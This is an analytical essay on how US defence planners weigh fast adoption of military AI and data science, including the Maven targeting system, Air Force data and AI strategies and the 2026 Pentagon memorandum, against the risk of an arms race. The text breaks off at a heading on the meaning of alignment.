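# Military AI and Great-Power Competition: How Defence Planners Weigh Data Science Adoption Against the Risk of an Arms Race

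## What defence planners are deciding, and what counts as an arms race

Military data science means collecting, cleaning, linking and modelling an armed force's data so that people or machines can use it to make decisions. Much of what officials now call military artificial intelligence (AI) grows out of this work. It is software that learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases, for example to recognise a vehicle in a photograph, estimate when a pump will fail or propose a plan of attack. Many states are introducing such software into their forces, and American officials often cite their rivals' progress as a reason to hurry. For each new tool, planners must choose whether to field it now with limited testing or later with more, and a rival may be facing the same choice about a similar tool.

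A US Air Force experiment illustrates the choice between fielding a tool early and waiting to improve it. In the second of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 battle problems in an hour, using software that had been in development for only two weeks. The U.S. Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025, rated the software's accuracy as on a par with human performance. In one case, however, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. A commander who fields the 70% version gets the speed at once but has to catch about three bad plans in ten, while one who waits gets a better tool but does not know what the opponent has fielded in the meantime. Because the fix was small, a commander could reasonably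 wait a little for it or field the tool and patch it later.

### Three uses in an air force

Forecasting part failures is probably the easiest use of military AI to check, because people can see whether a part left in the aircraft fails. The U.S. Air Force's *PANDA* page, on its Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, describes two methods. One uses a component's past failures to predict when it will fail again. The other uses sensors on the aircraft to find readings that suggest a part is wearing out. Mechanics can then replace the part before it breaks, supply officers can send spares ahead, and mission planners can pick the most reliable aircraft.

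Even here, releasing a tool too early causes problems. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the Right Fit for Predictive Military Maintenance?* quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on the Navy's first shipboard demonstration of predictive maintenance. The crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second demonstration on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted on the prompts more often.

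Militaries automate the search for objects in imagery because they have too few analysts. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US military, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its data could triple within five to ten years. Its answer is computer vision, in which models learn from labelled images and then mark likely objects in new ones.

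The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, marks objects with yellow boxes on live video. A user can select a boxed object, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one and orders the strike. CSIS quotes an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Because this compares an exercise with a war, it is better evidence about workload than about results in combat.

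The DASH experiments concern a third use, the drafting of operational plans. Officers call each candidate plan a course of action. It might specify which aircraft to send against which threat, and in what order. At the third DASH, in Las Vegas in September 2025, machines were meant to explore many courses of action and people to execute only some, as the U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* explains. Errors are harder to spot here than in maintenance because nobody finds out whether a rejected plan would have worked.

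### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

All three uses are decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options, such as targets, to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from those whose operator can watch an engagement and halt it (a human "on the loop") and from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human has selected ("in the loop"). Some missiles that guide themselves to a target after launch are semi-autonomous.

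US policy prohibits none of these, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. A human decision about when, where and why to use a weapon can satisfy the rule, even if nobody controls the weapon by hand afterwards.

In practice, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear, because some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A new order could move such a weapon across the line without any change to the hardware. Decision-support software, by contrast, can shape a lethal decision without being a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*,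 object that Directive 3000.09 leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, although its errors and biases can reach the person who gives the order. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes a modest remedy in which units would appoint officers to record software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

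### Who decides, and how far ahead

In the United States, the armed services, the Pentagon's civilian leadership and Congress share the decision. The Air Force, which sits with the Space Force inside the Department of the Air Force (DAF), runs its own programmes, including PANDA and DASH. The Pentagon's leaders decide what all the services will share. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning a formally approved purchase with a place in the budget. He also moved its oversight to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the Pentagon.

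Autonomous weapons covered by Directive 3000.09 need extra approval. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need". Even after approval, a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. For software updated every few weeks, this retesting could be a greater burden than the approvals.

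Congress controls the money and writes the statutes. The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management platform. By law, the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and notify Congress of waivers. The secretary must also report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

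The Senate and House differed in 2026 over how much further Congress should go. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate draft set detailed rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president gave the secretary 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that month, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement.

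Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 as a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the memo's timetable, which aims for a first working capability by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come, so some of the work could continue without a statute.

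Software may take two weeks to write, but aircraft take decades to develop. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that the F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to first operational deployment, yet entered production before its first test flight. A slow programme can still rush an important step. Planners also have to look far ahead because an aircraft programme needs funds from Congress every year it runs. A planner who starts a combat aircraft today therefore has to guess, on thin evidence, what China will be flying in ten or twenty years.

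### What counts as an arms race

Great-power competition is the US planning term for long-term rivalry with China and Russia short of war. The term applies whether or not the rivalry makes any state arm faster. "Arms race" is a narrower term for a build-up in which two or more states arm faster because of each other. It is hard to test whether a build-up fits this definition, because nobody can observe how fast each state would have armed without its rivals.

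One way to identify an arms race is to look at growth in military spending. Scharre uses a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, must raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and must do so because of their rivalry rather than domestic politics. Wallace took annual growth of 4 to 5 percent, after inflation, as the historical norm, and put growth in arms races above 10 percent and sometimes as high as 20 to 25 percent. A budget doubles in 14 to 18 years at the normal rate, in about seven years at 10 percent and in about three at 25 percent. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none.

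By this test, a state that modernises its forces is not automatically racing, even if it has a particular rival in mind. An air force that replaces paper maintenance logs with software may well mention China in the budget request while its total spending grows at the usual pace. Commercial rivalry also differs from an arms race. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that AI companies compete for profit and that the most reliable measures of their success are revenue and market share. Most of what they sell is not a weapon. But a commercial advance can become a military one with little delay, as when Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Whether the present rivalry passes the test is in dispute, and Scharre, in an interview with Rodriguez, preferred to call it an "adoption competition".

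States can make each other less safe without a surge in spending. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond. Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, and arming is sometimes still rational even when a response is certain.

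Strategic stability exists when no side has a strong incentive to strike first or escalate, even in a crisis. A weapon can undermine that stability without being fired. If one state seems about to gain the means to disable another's nuclear forces, the threatened state may decide that striking early is safer than waiting. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) raises this danger about advanced military AI.

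### The case for speed and the arms-race objection

The case for speed has four steps:

1. Early adoption of military AI gives a large advantage.
2. Rivals are adopting it fast.
3. Rivals would not match restraint if the United States slowed down.
4. Delay therefore costs more than fielding imperfect systems.

Planners mostly think of advantage as decision advantage, which means deciding faster or better than an opponent. Scharre describes a broader kind, recalling that Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890 while Russia's rose by 7 percent, and that military power followed. His example concerns whole economies, though, and an air force's software is a small part of one. Those who favour speed over restraint can point to the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, which expected Russia and China to field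 systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth accepted the risks of imperfect AI because he considered them smaller than the risks of moving too slowly.

The arms-race objection also has four steps:

1. Rivals read a build-up as a threat and answer it.
2. Pressure to keep up cuts testing.
3. Faster, less-tested systems make accidents and escalation likelier.
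4. Mutual haste therefore leaves both sides less safe.

The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials have said the United States "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. That position can seem prudent to a planner in Washington, but a planner in Beijing can take it to mean that the United States will respond to any Chinese programme with its own, and may therefore want a head start.

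The clearest example of how schedule pressure affects testing is an older programme, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Its managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition brought down an Osprey and killed 19 service members. The pressure came from schedules and a funding deadline, so the example supports the objection about AI only if rivalry affects a programme in the same way.

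Pressure to make decisions faster can cause escalation. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they're bad". An air force that fears this has a reason to automate more of its own decisions, and so does its opponent. Scharre compares the result with high-speed trading, where automated orders have helped cause sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt a market for a few minutes, but states have no regulator above them, so the combatants would have to pause a fast-moving battle themselves.

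The two arguments are partly compatible, since someone can believe both that AI gives a large advantage and that haste causes accidents. They differ on how much a rival's pace depends on one's own. If China will adopt AI at the same speed whatever the United States does, a planner has to weigh the risks of delay against the risks of faulty systems. If China speeds up in response, the planner also has to consider that the response removes part of the advantage and creates new dangers. A rival might also speed up when the United States hurries but not slow down when the United States holds back, in which case both arguments are right about how the rival behaves.

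Different steps need different kinds of evidence. Field trials and wartime use show how large the advantage is and how often systems fail. Procurement and budget data can show how fast rivals are adopting and, less easily, whether they are reacting to each other. The best evidence on the claim that rivals would not match restraint comes from diplomatic cases in which one state held back and others did or did not follow. Planning documents and directives record what officials intend and which tests they shorten or keep. Wargames, survey experiments and the history of earlier arms races provide evidence about escalation, and that history also includes cases in which being early helped or did not. Formal models can show under what conditions either conclusion follows from its premises, but they supply no facts about China or the Air Force.

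## Planning documents: how the US Air Force has planned for data and AI, 2018–2026

Between 2018 and 2026, the US Air Force wrote or paid for a series of public documents on how it should use data and AI. The documents nearly always cite rivals as a reason to move faster, but rarely discuss whether those rivals might move faster in response. Outside analysts gave the clearest warning of this, and the Air Force had it in 2018, before publishing its own AI strategy.

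### Plans for 2030

In May 2018, 25 experts spent five days at George Mason University in Virginia imagining what AI might do for the Air Force of 2030. The Air Force's research office paid for the workshop, and professional facilitators ran it. More than 100 scientists from universities, companies and government contributed, most of them online. Olds (2019) published the results in *Ideas Lab for Imagining Artificial Intelligence and Augmented Cognition in the USAF*, under the heading "The AI Acceleration". The forecasts are uneven. Olds and 21 co-authors expected self-driving vehicles and digital assistants by 2025, which was about right, but they also expected gene editing to improve the connection between brains and machines by 2025 and cyborgs to exist by 2030.

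Their recommendations were more practical. They wanted the Air Force to watch foreign research, set up a committee of outside scientists and appoint an "executive data architect" to oversee the collection and protection of data on equipment, supplies and people. They also urged it to invest at least as heavily as China and Russia, and warned that limits the Air Force adopted voluntarily might not bind other countries. The claim that rivals would not match restraint is central to the case for speed, but it takes up one sentence in the executive summary, where it appears as something the group simply recognised.

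The opposite worry, that rivals might react to what the Air Force builds, appears in a list of research questions about the future workforce. One question is about how global competition, or a global response, to an enhanced military workforce would influence something, but the sentence is incomplete and the thing influenced is missing.

The U.S. Air Force (2019) took a broader view in its science and technology strategy for 2030. The secretary and the chief of staff ordered the strategy. Its drafters canvassed experts across the country, worked out which capabilities the other services would need from the Air Force, and reviewed how leading public and private organisations run their research. They chose five capabilities to pursue:

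- constant awareness of what adversaries are doing anywhere in the world
- communications that survive jamming
- fast and effective decisions
- large numbers of cheap, unpredictable systems
- quicker attacks at longer range

The Air Force set an initial target of spending at least 20% of its annual science and technology budget on work it considered transformational, including high-risk prototypes called vanguards. It expected AI to help most with decision-making, which it saw as a "continuous race" to be faster and better than adversaries. It also said commercial AI would not be enough, for reasons including noisy data from mismatched sensors, too few training examples, and the high level of trust that lethal operations require.

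One goal of this strategy was to confront an adversary with so many possible threats that it would spend resources on dangers it might never meet. This complicates the arms-race objection, which treats a rival's response as a drawback, because the Air Force was partly trying to provoke one. Money that China spends on defences against an imaginary drone swarm cannot go into missiles. But the approach works only if the rival responds wastefully, and if it responds well, the Air Force has helped to create a new threat.

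The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published later in 2019, was in effect the service's first AI strategy. It called for common standards for training data, and for searchable data stores open to anyone with the right credentials. It argued that AI had already spread through commerce, so no government could contain it, and that "second place will be of ever diminishing value". An American or Chinese planner who believes this has little reason to hold back, whatever the rival is doing.

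### What the Air Force's own analysts told it

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a federally funded centre that studies policy for the Air Force. In 2017 the service's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources asked RAND to examine the ethics of military AI. For *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 Americans online and read Chinese and Russian sources. They concluded that competition "could escalate into a full-blown arms race", in which states would rush systems into service without the policies needed to keep them safe and reliable.

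They nevertheless advised the Air Force to compete. They wrote that to stay out of a field where potential adversaries are building dangerous capabilities "is to cede the field", which they called unacceptable. They wanted precautions at every stage of development and testing. They also wanted the Air Force to work with other Pentagon offices and the State Department to explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia, which are steps rivals take to reassure each other and lower the risk of an accidental clash.

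The analysts thought such talks might work because, whatever Beijing and Moscow think about ethics, no leader wants a weapon that is unreliable or that an enemy can hack. Governments that prize central control may want one even less. But Morgan and colleagues, whose study is the most cautious of these, also advised that American forces should be able to match an adversary that began using fully autonomous weapons.

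A second RAND project followed AI as one of about three dozen trends, alongside ageing alliances, rising seas and the spread of smartphones. Its researchers looked ahead to 2030 because the Air Force has to produce a new strategy every couple of years but needs at least a decade to build new forces, as Raphael Cohen, who oversaw the project, explained in RAND's *The Future of Warfare* (2020). *Peering into the Crystal Ball* (Cohen, Chandler and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with more than 120 experts from over 50 institutions in nine countries, including China. The researchers expected a "restraint gap" between democracies, whose publics object to civilian casualties, and adversaries who face less of that pressure.

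The RAND researchers were less sure than the Air Force that AI would favour the United States. In a table of trends, Cohen and colleagues rated its effect on American qualitative superiority as negative. Morgan and Cohen (2020), in *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, suggested that AI could restore that superiority if the United States used it well. Both can be right, because a technology can help the United States and still help China more. Morgan and Cohen concluded that the United States "cannot afford to not develop" AI while China and Russia pursue it so aggressively, but added that leaders would have to manage serious risks.

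Such forecasts deserve some suspicion. Cohen and colleagues themselves quote Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, who joked about American attempts since Vietnam to predict the next war that "we have never gotten it right".

Officials used the term "arms race" more freely in public remarks than in strategies. In 2018 Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defence, called for more investment in AI and said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". In 2020 Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In these remarks, both men argued for more effort, and neither treated the race itself as the danger. Scharre cites both remarks in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and disputes the label.

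### The view to 2050

Congress ordered the Department of the Air Force to describe what its forces should look like in 2050. In December 2024, the department responded with a 17-page report that cost about $20,200 in staff time (Department of the Air Force, 2024). The report described a future force without explaining how to build it. The department expected many more uncrewed aircraft, more weapons fired from a distance, less dependence on fixed bases and a much larger Space Force. In cyber and electronic warfare, it expected machines to make crucial decisions too quickly for any person to intervene.

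Rivalry is a theme throughout the report. The department described the United States as racing China, and to a lesser degree Russia, for the lead in military technology. It argued that as AI improves, the United States will either give computers more authority, as a supervisor does with an employee who has improved, or fall behind adversaries who adapt more quickly. The comparison leaves out a third possibility, that the United States could give computers more authority before their performance justifies it because it fears a competitor.

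The department also predicted that arms control would not limit the major powers' nuclear or conventional forces, because a three-way agreement would be difficult to reach and China was not interested. It allowed that a nuclear detonation might change minds. The prediction is weak evidence that rivals would not match restraint on AI, since it concerns other weapons. A planner who treats it as settled also has no reason to prepare for the talks that might prove it wrong.

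Another assumption weakens the case for speed. The department expected rivals to copy any advance in computing or sensing quickly, making the advantage temporary. If China needs two years to copy a new tool, fielding it early gives the Air Force a two-year lead. That lead matters a great deal if war comes in that time, or if the lead deters one. Otherwise, the Air Force gains no lasting advantage, and its rival now has the tool too. The department instead concluded that it should keep improving without pause. Two states that both do this will be racing in the ordinary sense of the word, even if neither spends enough to meet Wallace's test.

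The report accounts for how one side's weapons provoke the other's. It predicts that American forces will spread their capabilities across networks and that adversaries will build weapons against those networks in response. It calls the stationing of nuclear weapons in space "highly destabilizing", but raises no such concern in its pages on AI.

The Air Force also issued Doctrine Note 25-1 on artificial intelligence. Doctrine concerns how airmen should think about operations, so the note has less bearing than the two strategies that followed in 2026 on what the department buys and how soon.

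### The 2026 Data Strategy

On 17 April 2026 the Department of the Air Force cleared a new *Data Strategy* for publication. Its chief data and AI office controls the document, which sets a direction into 2031. The strategy's main finding is that most of the department's data is "undiscoverable and inaccessible" because staff have not labelled or catalogued it properly. The missing labels are metadata, which records details such as what a file contains, who made it and when. The department gives no figure for "most".

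It wants its data to have seven properties, known by the acronym VAULTIS. The last column of the table applies each property to a record of an engine repair.

| Property | What the department wants | For an engine record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | Users can discover the data in a catalogue | An engineer at another base can find out that the record exists |
| Accessible | Authorised users can get it readily | The engineer can open it without asking the squadron for a copy |
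| Understandable | Clear documentation explains it | A data dictionary gives the meaning of each fault code |
| Linked | The architecture connects related data | The record leads to the same engine's flying hours and earlier repairs |
| Trustworthy | Systems track where the data came from and what happened to it | The engineer can see who entered the record and who changed it |
| Interoperable | Systems share a common representation | Two bases write the same part number in the same way |
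| Secure | Protection stops unauthorised discovery, access, use or destruction | A spy cannot learn which aircraft are unfit to fly |

An organisation can copy all its data into one central store, or it can leave the data where it is and make it findable. The department prefers the second approach, which engineers call a data mesh. It says staff currently rely on central platforms that often give them incomplete feeds, because each feed was built for a particular use.

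In the mesh, responsibility for data belongs to data domains, which are groups led by the people who know a subject best. A general or a senior civilian heads each domain and answers for the quality of its data. The domain turns raw records, which are whatever a system saved, into data products. A data product is a set of records designed for other people to use, with definitions and quality checks, and improved over time.

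The department would provide only a thin layer of shared technology. Its main part is a catalogue, which the strategy calls the "single front door". The catalogue gathers metadata from every domain but does not move the data itself. Users search it by meaning or keyword, then request the data through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to request information from another. An identity system checks who each user is and what they may see.

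This design lets the people who understand the data make decisions about it. It also creates an incentive problem, because each domain has to spend staff time cleaning records mostly for others' benefit. The department plans to fund the catalogue centrally, but it admits that commanders lack the money, policy and people to put data readiness ahead of their other work. It is also short of data architects and engineers, and a mesh requires them in many offices. A central store would need fewer of them, though they would know less about the engines.

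Progress will be hard to judge from outside. The department wants to share data faster and give users access to a larger share of it, but it publishes no starting figures or targets for either goal. It also lists its "inability to measure data readiness" among its deficiencies. It could therefore report improvement in 2031 without anyone being able to tell how large the improvement was.

### An engine record on its way to a forecast

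A mechanic in a fighter squadron might remove a fuel pump because the engine has been vibrating, then record the pump's serial number, its flying hours and a fault code. An engineer at another base might want to combine her record with thousands of others to predict which pumps will fail next. The department's strategy names no maintenance system, and its PANDA software already turns some records into forecasts, so this example only illustrates how the problems the department lists could hold up a record.

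If a mechanic swaps two digits of a pump's serial number, the broken pump loses its history and a healthy pump elsewhere is recorded as having failed. The department counts human error in data entry among its problems, though it worries most about errors in personnel records. Even correct entries can be misread, because two squadrons might use different codes for vibration. Without shared definitions, a program that reads both squadrons' records will treat the same fault as two different ones.

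The engineer first has to find the record. The department has no self-service catalogue, so he must know which squadrons keep such records or ask around. He may find a central platform whose feed was built to count spare parts and leaves out flying hours. So he arranges a direct link to one squadron's system and copies the record. The copy starts to go out of date at once, and the next engineer with the same question builds another link. The department blames these point-to-point connections for delays, needless duplication and security worries.

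If he gives up and uses what he has, his forecast will be less accurate. Suppose the force flies 1,000 pumps of this type and 60 of them fail before 500 flying hours, a rate of 6%. The engineer's data covers 400 pumps, mostly at bases with mild weather, and includes 12 failures, a rate of 3%. He tells the supply officers to expect 30 failures across the force, and they end up 30 pumps short. His model is sound, but he had no way of knowing that the other 600 pumps failed at a rate of 8%.

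Under the new design, software would label the mechanic's record as soon as she saved it. The domain responsible for maintenance data would check the record against quality rules and add it to a data product, perhaps a list of every pump removal with hours and cause. The engineer would find that list in the catalogue, read what each code means and request the records through an API. He could also trace their lineage, the department's term for the systems the data has passed through and the changes made to it.

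A rule can reject a serial number that does not exist, but it would miss a mistyped number that belongs to another real pump. Catching that error requires a link to the aircraft's records, which would show the other pump still flying on a different jet. People also have to be convinced to act on a good forecast. In the Navy's first shipboard demonstration of predictive maintenance, the crew did not act on the prompts.

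The Air Force has known about this kind of problem for years. Its 2019 annex called for searchable data stores, and Olds and colleagues called for a data architect the same year. Seven years later the department still lacked the catalogue, though its planning documents had throughout cited competition with China and Russia as a reason to hurry. The data is still unlabelled, which suggests that fear of a rival is not enough to get dull work done. That fear may have motivated more exciting projects instead. The department complains that attractive charts compete for attention with the quality of the underlying data.

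### The 2026 AI Strategy

The Department of the Air Force (2026) cleared an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for publication on the same day as the *Data Strategy*. It followed the Pentagon's own AI strategy of January 2026 and shares its urgency. The department wants to become an "AI-first force", and it names five mission areas:

- **Decision superiority:** helping commanders observe, understand, decide and act faster than an opponent, including with autonomous systems.
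- **Readiness and sustainment:** keeping more aircraft and equipment available through better maintenance and supply.
- **Enterprise optimisation and workforce augmentation:** speeding up office work and giving all personnel a general-purpose assistant.
- **Training, education, modelling and simulation:** making practice more realistic and fitting it to the individual.
- **Research, development and modernisation:** shortening the path from an idea to a working system.

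It also includes commitments on assurance, meaning the evidence that a system is safe, secure and does what its users expect. AI systems will be secure by design and have fallbacks that keep a mission going if they fail. Testing will continue after a system enters service, and will cover cyber resilience and safety as well as performance. The amount of assurance will depend on the mission's risk, which is sensible because a program that drafts emails needs less scrutiny than one that proposes targets.

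The same pages tell testers to work "at the speed of war". Their goal is "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" rather than an exhaustive checklist that causes delay, but the department does not define "sufficient". The definition matters for software such as the DASH planning tool that gave valid recommendations 70% of the time. A tester could accept that rate if an officer checks every plan, but find it far too low if the plans go straight to pilots. The strategy tells testers to consider the risk but leaves them to set the threshold, while the people around them are under orders to move quickly.

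Oversight also changes, as the department's Data and AI Board moves from "a posture of risk management" to a mandate of "aggressive barrier removal". If the board cannot remove an obstacle, it can turn to a Pentagon board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The department says it will meet every legal obligation, and it favours vendors who allow their models to be used for "any lawful purpose". This leaves the law as the main fixed limit, and officials may challenge other rules that do not directly help the warfighter.

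The 2019 annex had a different emphasis. In it, the Air Force wrote that AI was not the solution to every problem, promised to field algorithms at "risk-appropriate speed and scale", and made public discussion of ethics an objective. The change fits the arms-race objection, which predicts that pressure to keep up will lead militaries to cut testing. In the later document's foreword, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink says that adversaries are "investing heavily", so the department must move quickly.

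But the text does not show that rivalry caused the change. A new administration that disliked bureaucracy had taken office, and the strategy also cites the defence secretary's domestic priorities, including "reviving the warrior ethos". A promise to test faster also does not prove that anyone has tested less, because an office can save time by dropping redundant paperwork and still run every useful test. Finding out whether testing was cut would require the test plans from before and after the change.

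### How much to believe a public strategy

Planners write these documents partly to get money. One stated purpose of the annex is to make AI a priority in budget proposals, and CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI* describes the annex as an attempt to influence the next budget and planning cycles. The 2050 report ends by warning Congress that the Air Force and Space Force will fall short without "the necessary resources". Citing a strong rival helps an armed service argue for more funding, so the number of times a strategy mentions adversaries is a poor measure of how much they influenced it.

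China and Russia clearly shape the choices in the science and technology strategy, but rivals have very little influence on the 2026 *Data Strategy*. The science and technology strategy includes communications that survive jamming and cheap aircraft that the service can accept losing, which make sense only against a capable enemy. Neither 2026 strategy names China. The *Data Strategy* says the department must keep pace with "near-peer competitors", but deleting those words would require no change to its catalogue, domains or seven properties.

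The 2019 annex does not mention an arms race, but this omission also needs careful interpretation. Someone in the Air Force had heard the argument, because the service had paid for the RAND study that made it. RAND shared its findings with the service in September 2018 and sent the draft report, with its warning, the next month. The annex's drafters may never have seen the study, which came from another office. They may also have read it and decided that a document meant to win funds was the wrong place for doubts. There may be franker discussion in an appendix that the Air Force did not publish with the annex, or in classified assessments.

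The 2026 strategies assign duties in detail, including who should report "bureaucratic friction" and to whom, but they give nobody the job of watching how rivals respond to the department's programmes. RAND's analysts thought the Air Force had a part in such work, since they addressed their recommendation on confidence-building measures to it as well as to the rest of the Pentagon, though one could argue that the work belongs to diplomats and the Pentagon's policy staff. Either way, the possibility of an arms race does not affect any task the department has publicly set itself.

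### The same work without a rival

Most of the data work would probably be worth doing even if the United States had no military rival, because its air force would still need to keep transport aircraft flying, pay its people correctly and avoid crashes. Olds and colleagues point to civilian firms that have used AI for similar jobs, such as the delivery company DHL, the farm-machinery maker John Deere and General Electric, which applied it to making aircraft engines. They credit AI with large reductions in shipping times and operating costs at such companies, after heavy investment and a struggle to break up separate stores of data. These firms have commercial rivals but do not face military attack.

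Three of the five mission areas in the *AI Strategy* (readiness, office work and training) would be worth improving even without an adversary. Decision superiority means little without an opponent. Research falls in between, because a shorter path from idea to product saves money whatever the product is, but the choice of products depends on the enemy. Some requirements of the data system also come from having an enemy, such as working when communications fail or spotting false data that an adversary has planted.

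This thought experiment is limited because, with no rival, the United States would keep a much smaller air force, so a catalogue that saves a little on each aircraft would save less in total. The more realistic comparison is with a rival that is less threatening or further behind. The department would then still want the catalogue, but could build it at a steadier pace and would have less reason to hurry its testers.

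When planners weigh the case for speed, they should therefore not count the whole value of better data as a gain from outpacing China, because the Air Force would benefit from lower repair costs even if China did the same. The arms-race objection also applies less widely, since a shared parts catalogue is unlikely to cause a crisis and a bad forecast of pump failures usually wastes money before it causes deaths.

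Better maintenance can still look somewhat threatening to a rival. If better forecasts raised the number of fighters ready to fly on a given day from 60 in every 100 to 70, the Air Force would gain ten usable aircraft without buying any. Its accountants might see only a saving, but a Chinese planner who learned of it would have to plan for ten more fighters.

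## Directives: how the Pentagon's 2026 orders weigh speed against caution

The Department of the Air Force's 2026 AI strategy followed a six-page memorandum that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The Department of War (2026) published it as an AI strategy for the whole Pentagon. In it, Hegseth told senior officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either risk.

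Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about software design, but he did not name China or any other rival. He wrote that American companies' inventions were driving the race and that the United States already had a lead to build on. This is quite different from an arms race in the sense of states arming faster because of each other. It is also an unusual argument for speed, because a country that is ahead has more time for testing.

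### What the memorandum orders

The memo was one of three that the Pentagon issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Its main instrument is a set of seven Pace-Setting Projects:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI.
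- **Agent Network** builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain" that runs from finding a target to striking it.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulations of combat.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is meant to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth did not explain.
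- **GenAI.mil** gives commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** does for office work what Agent Network does for battle.

Each project has its own leader, who reports every month, and had to hold a first demonstration with users within six months. Each service and command also had to name at least three more projects that would match the pace of the seven. The CDAO ranks all of them by speed and impact.

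Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models in use across the department within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. This leaves testers little time. If a thorough test took six weeks from release, a model would enter service about two weeks before the test ended. If the company released a new model every three months, waiting for the result would take up about half of the model's time as the latest version.

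An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can resolve the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. This rule would help an engineer whose colleagues won't share their engine records, but only if the engineer can find out that the records exist. To make data easier to find, Hegseth told the services to hand over their current data catalogues within 30 days, though the Air Force still lacked a self-service catalogue in April.

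A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers, next to contracting and hiring, and told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". He also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. These terms let the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it.

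He also ordered the CDAO to measure how quickly projects deploy software, how long each cycle of improvement takes, how many people use the tools and how the tools affect missions. He did not ask for a count of errors, accidents or near misses. The CDAO could include failures under "mission impact", but otherwise its monthly figures will cover the benefits of speed much better than the harms.

### What "alignment" can mean

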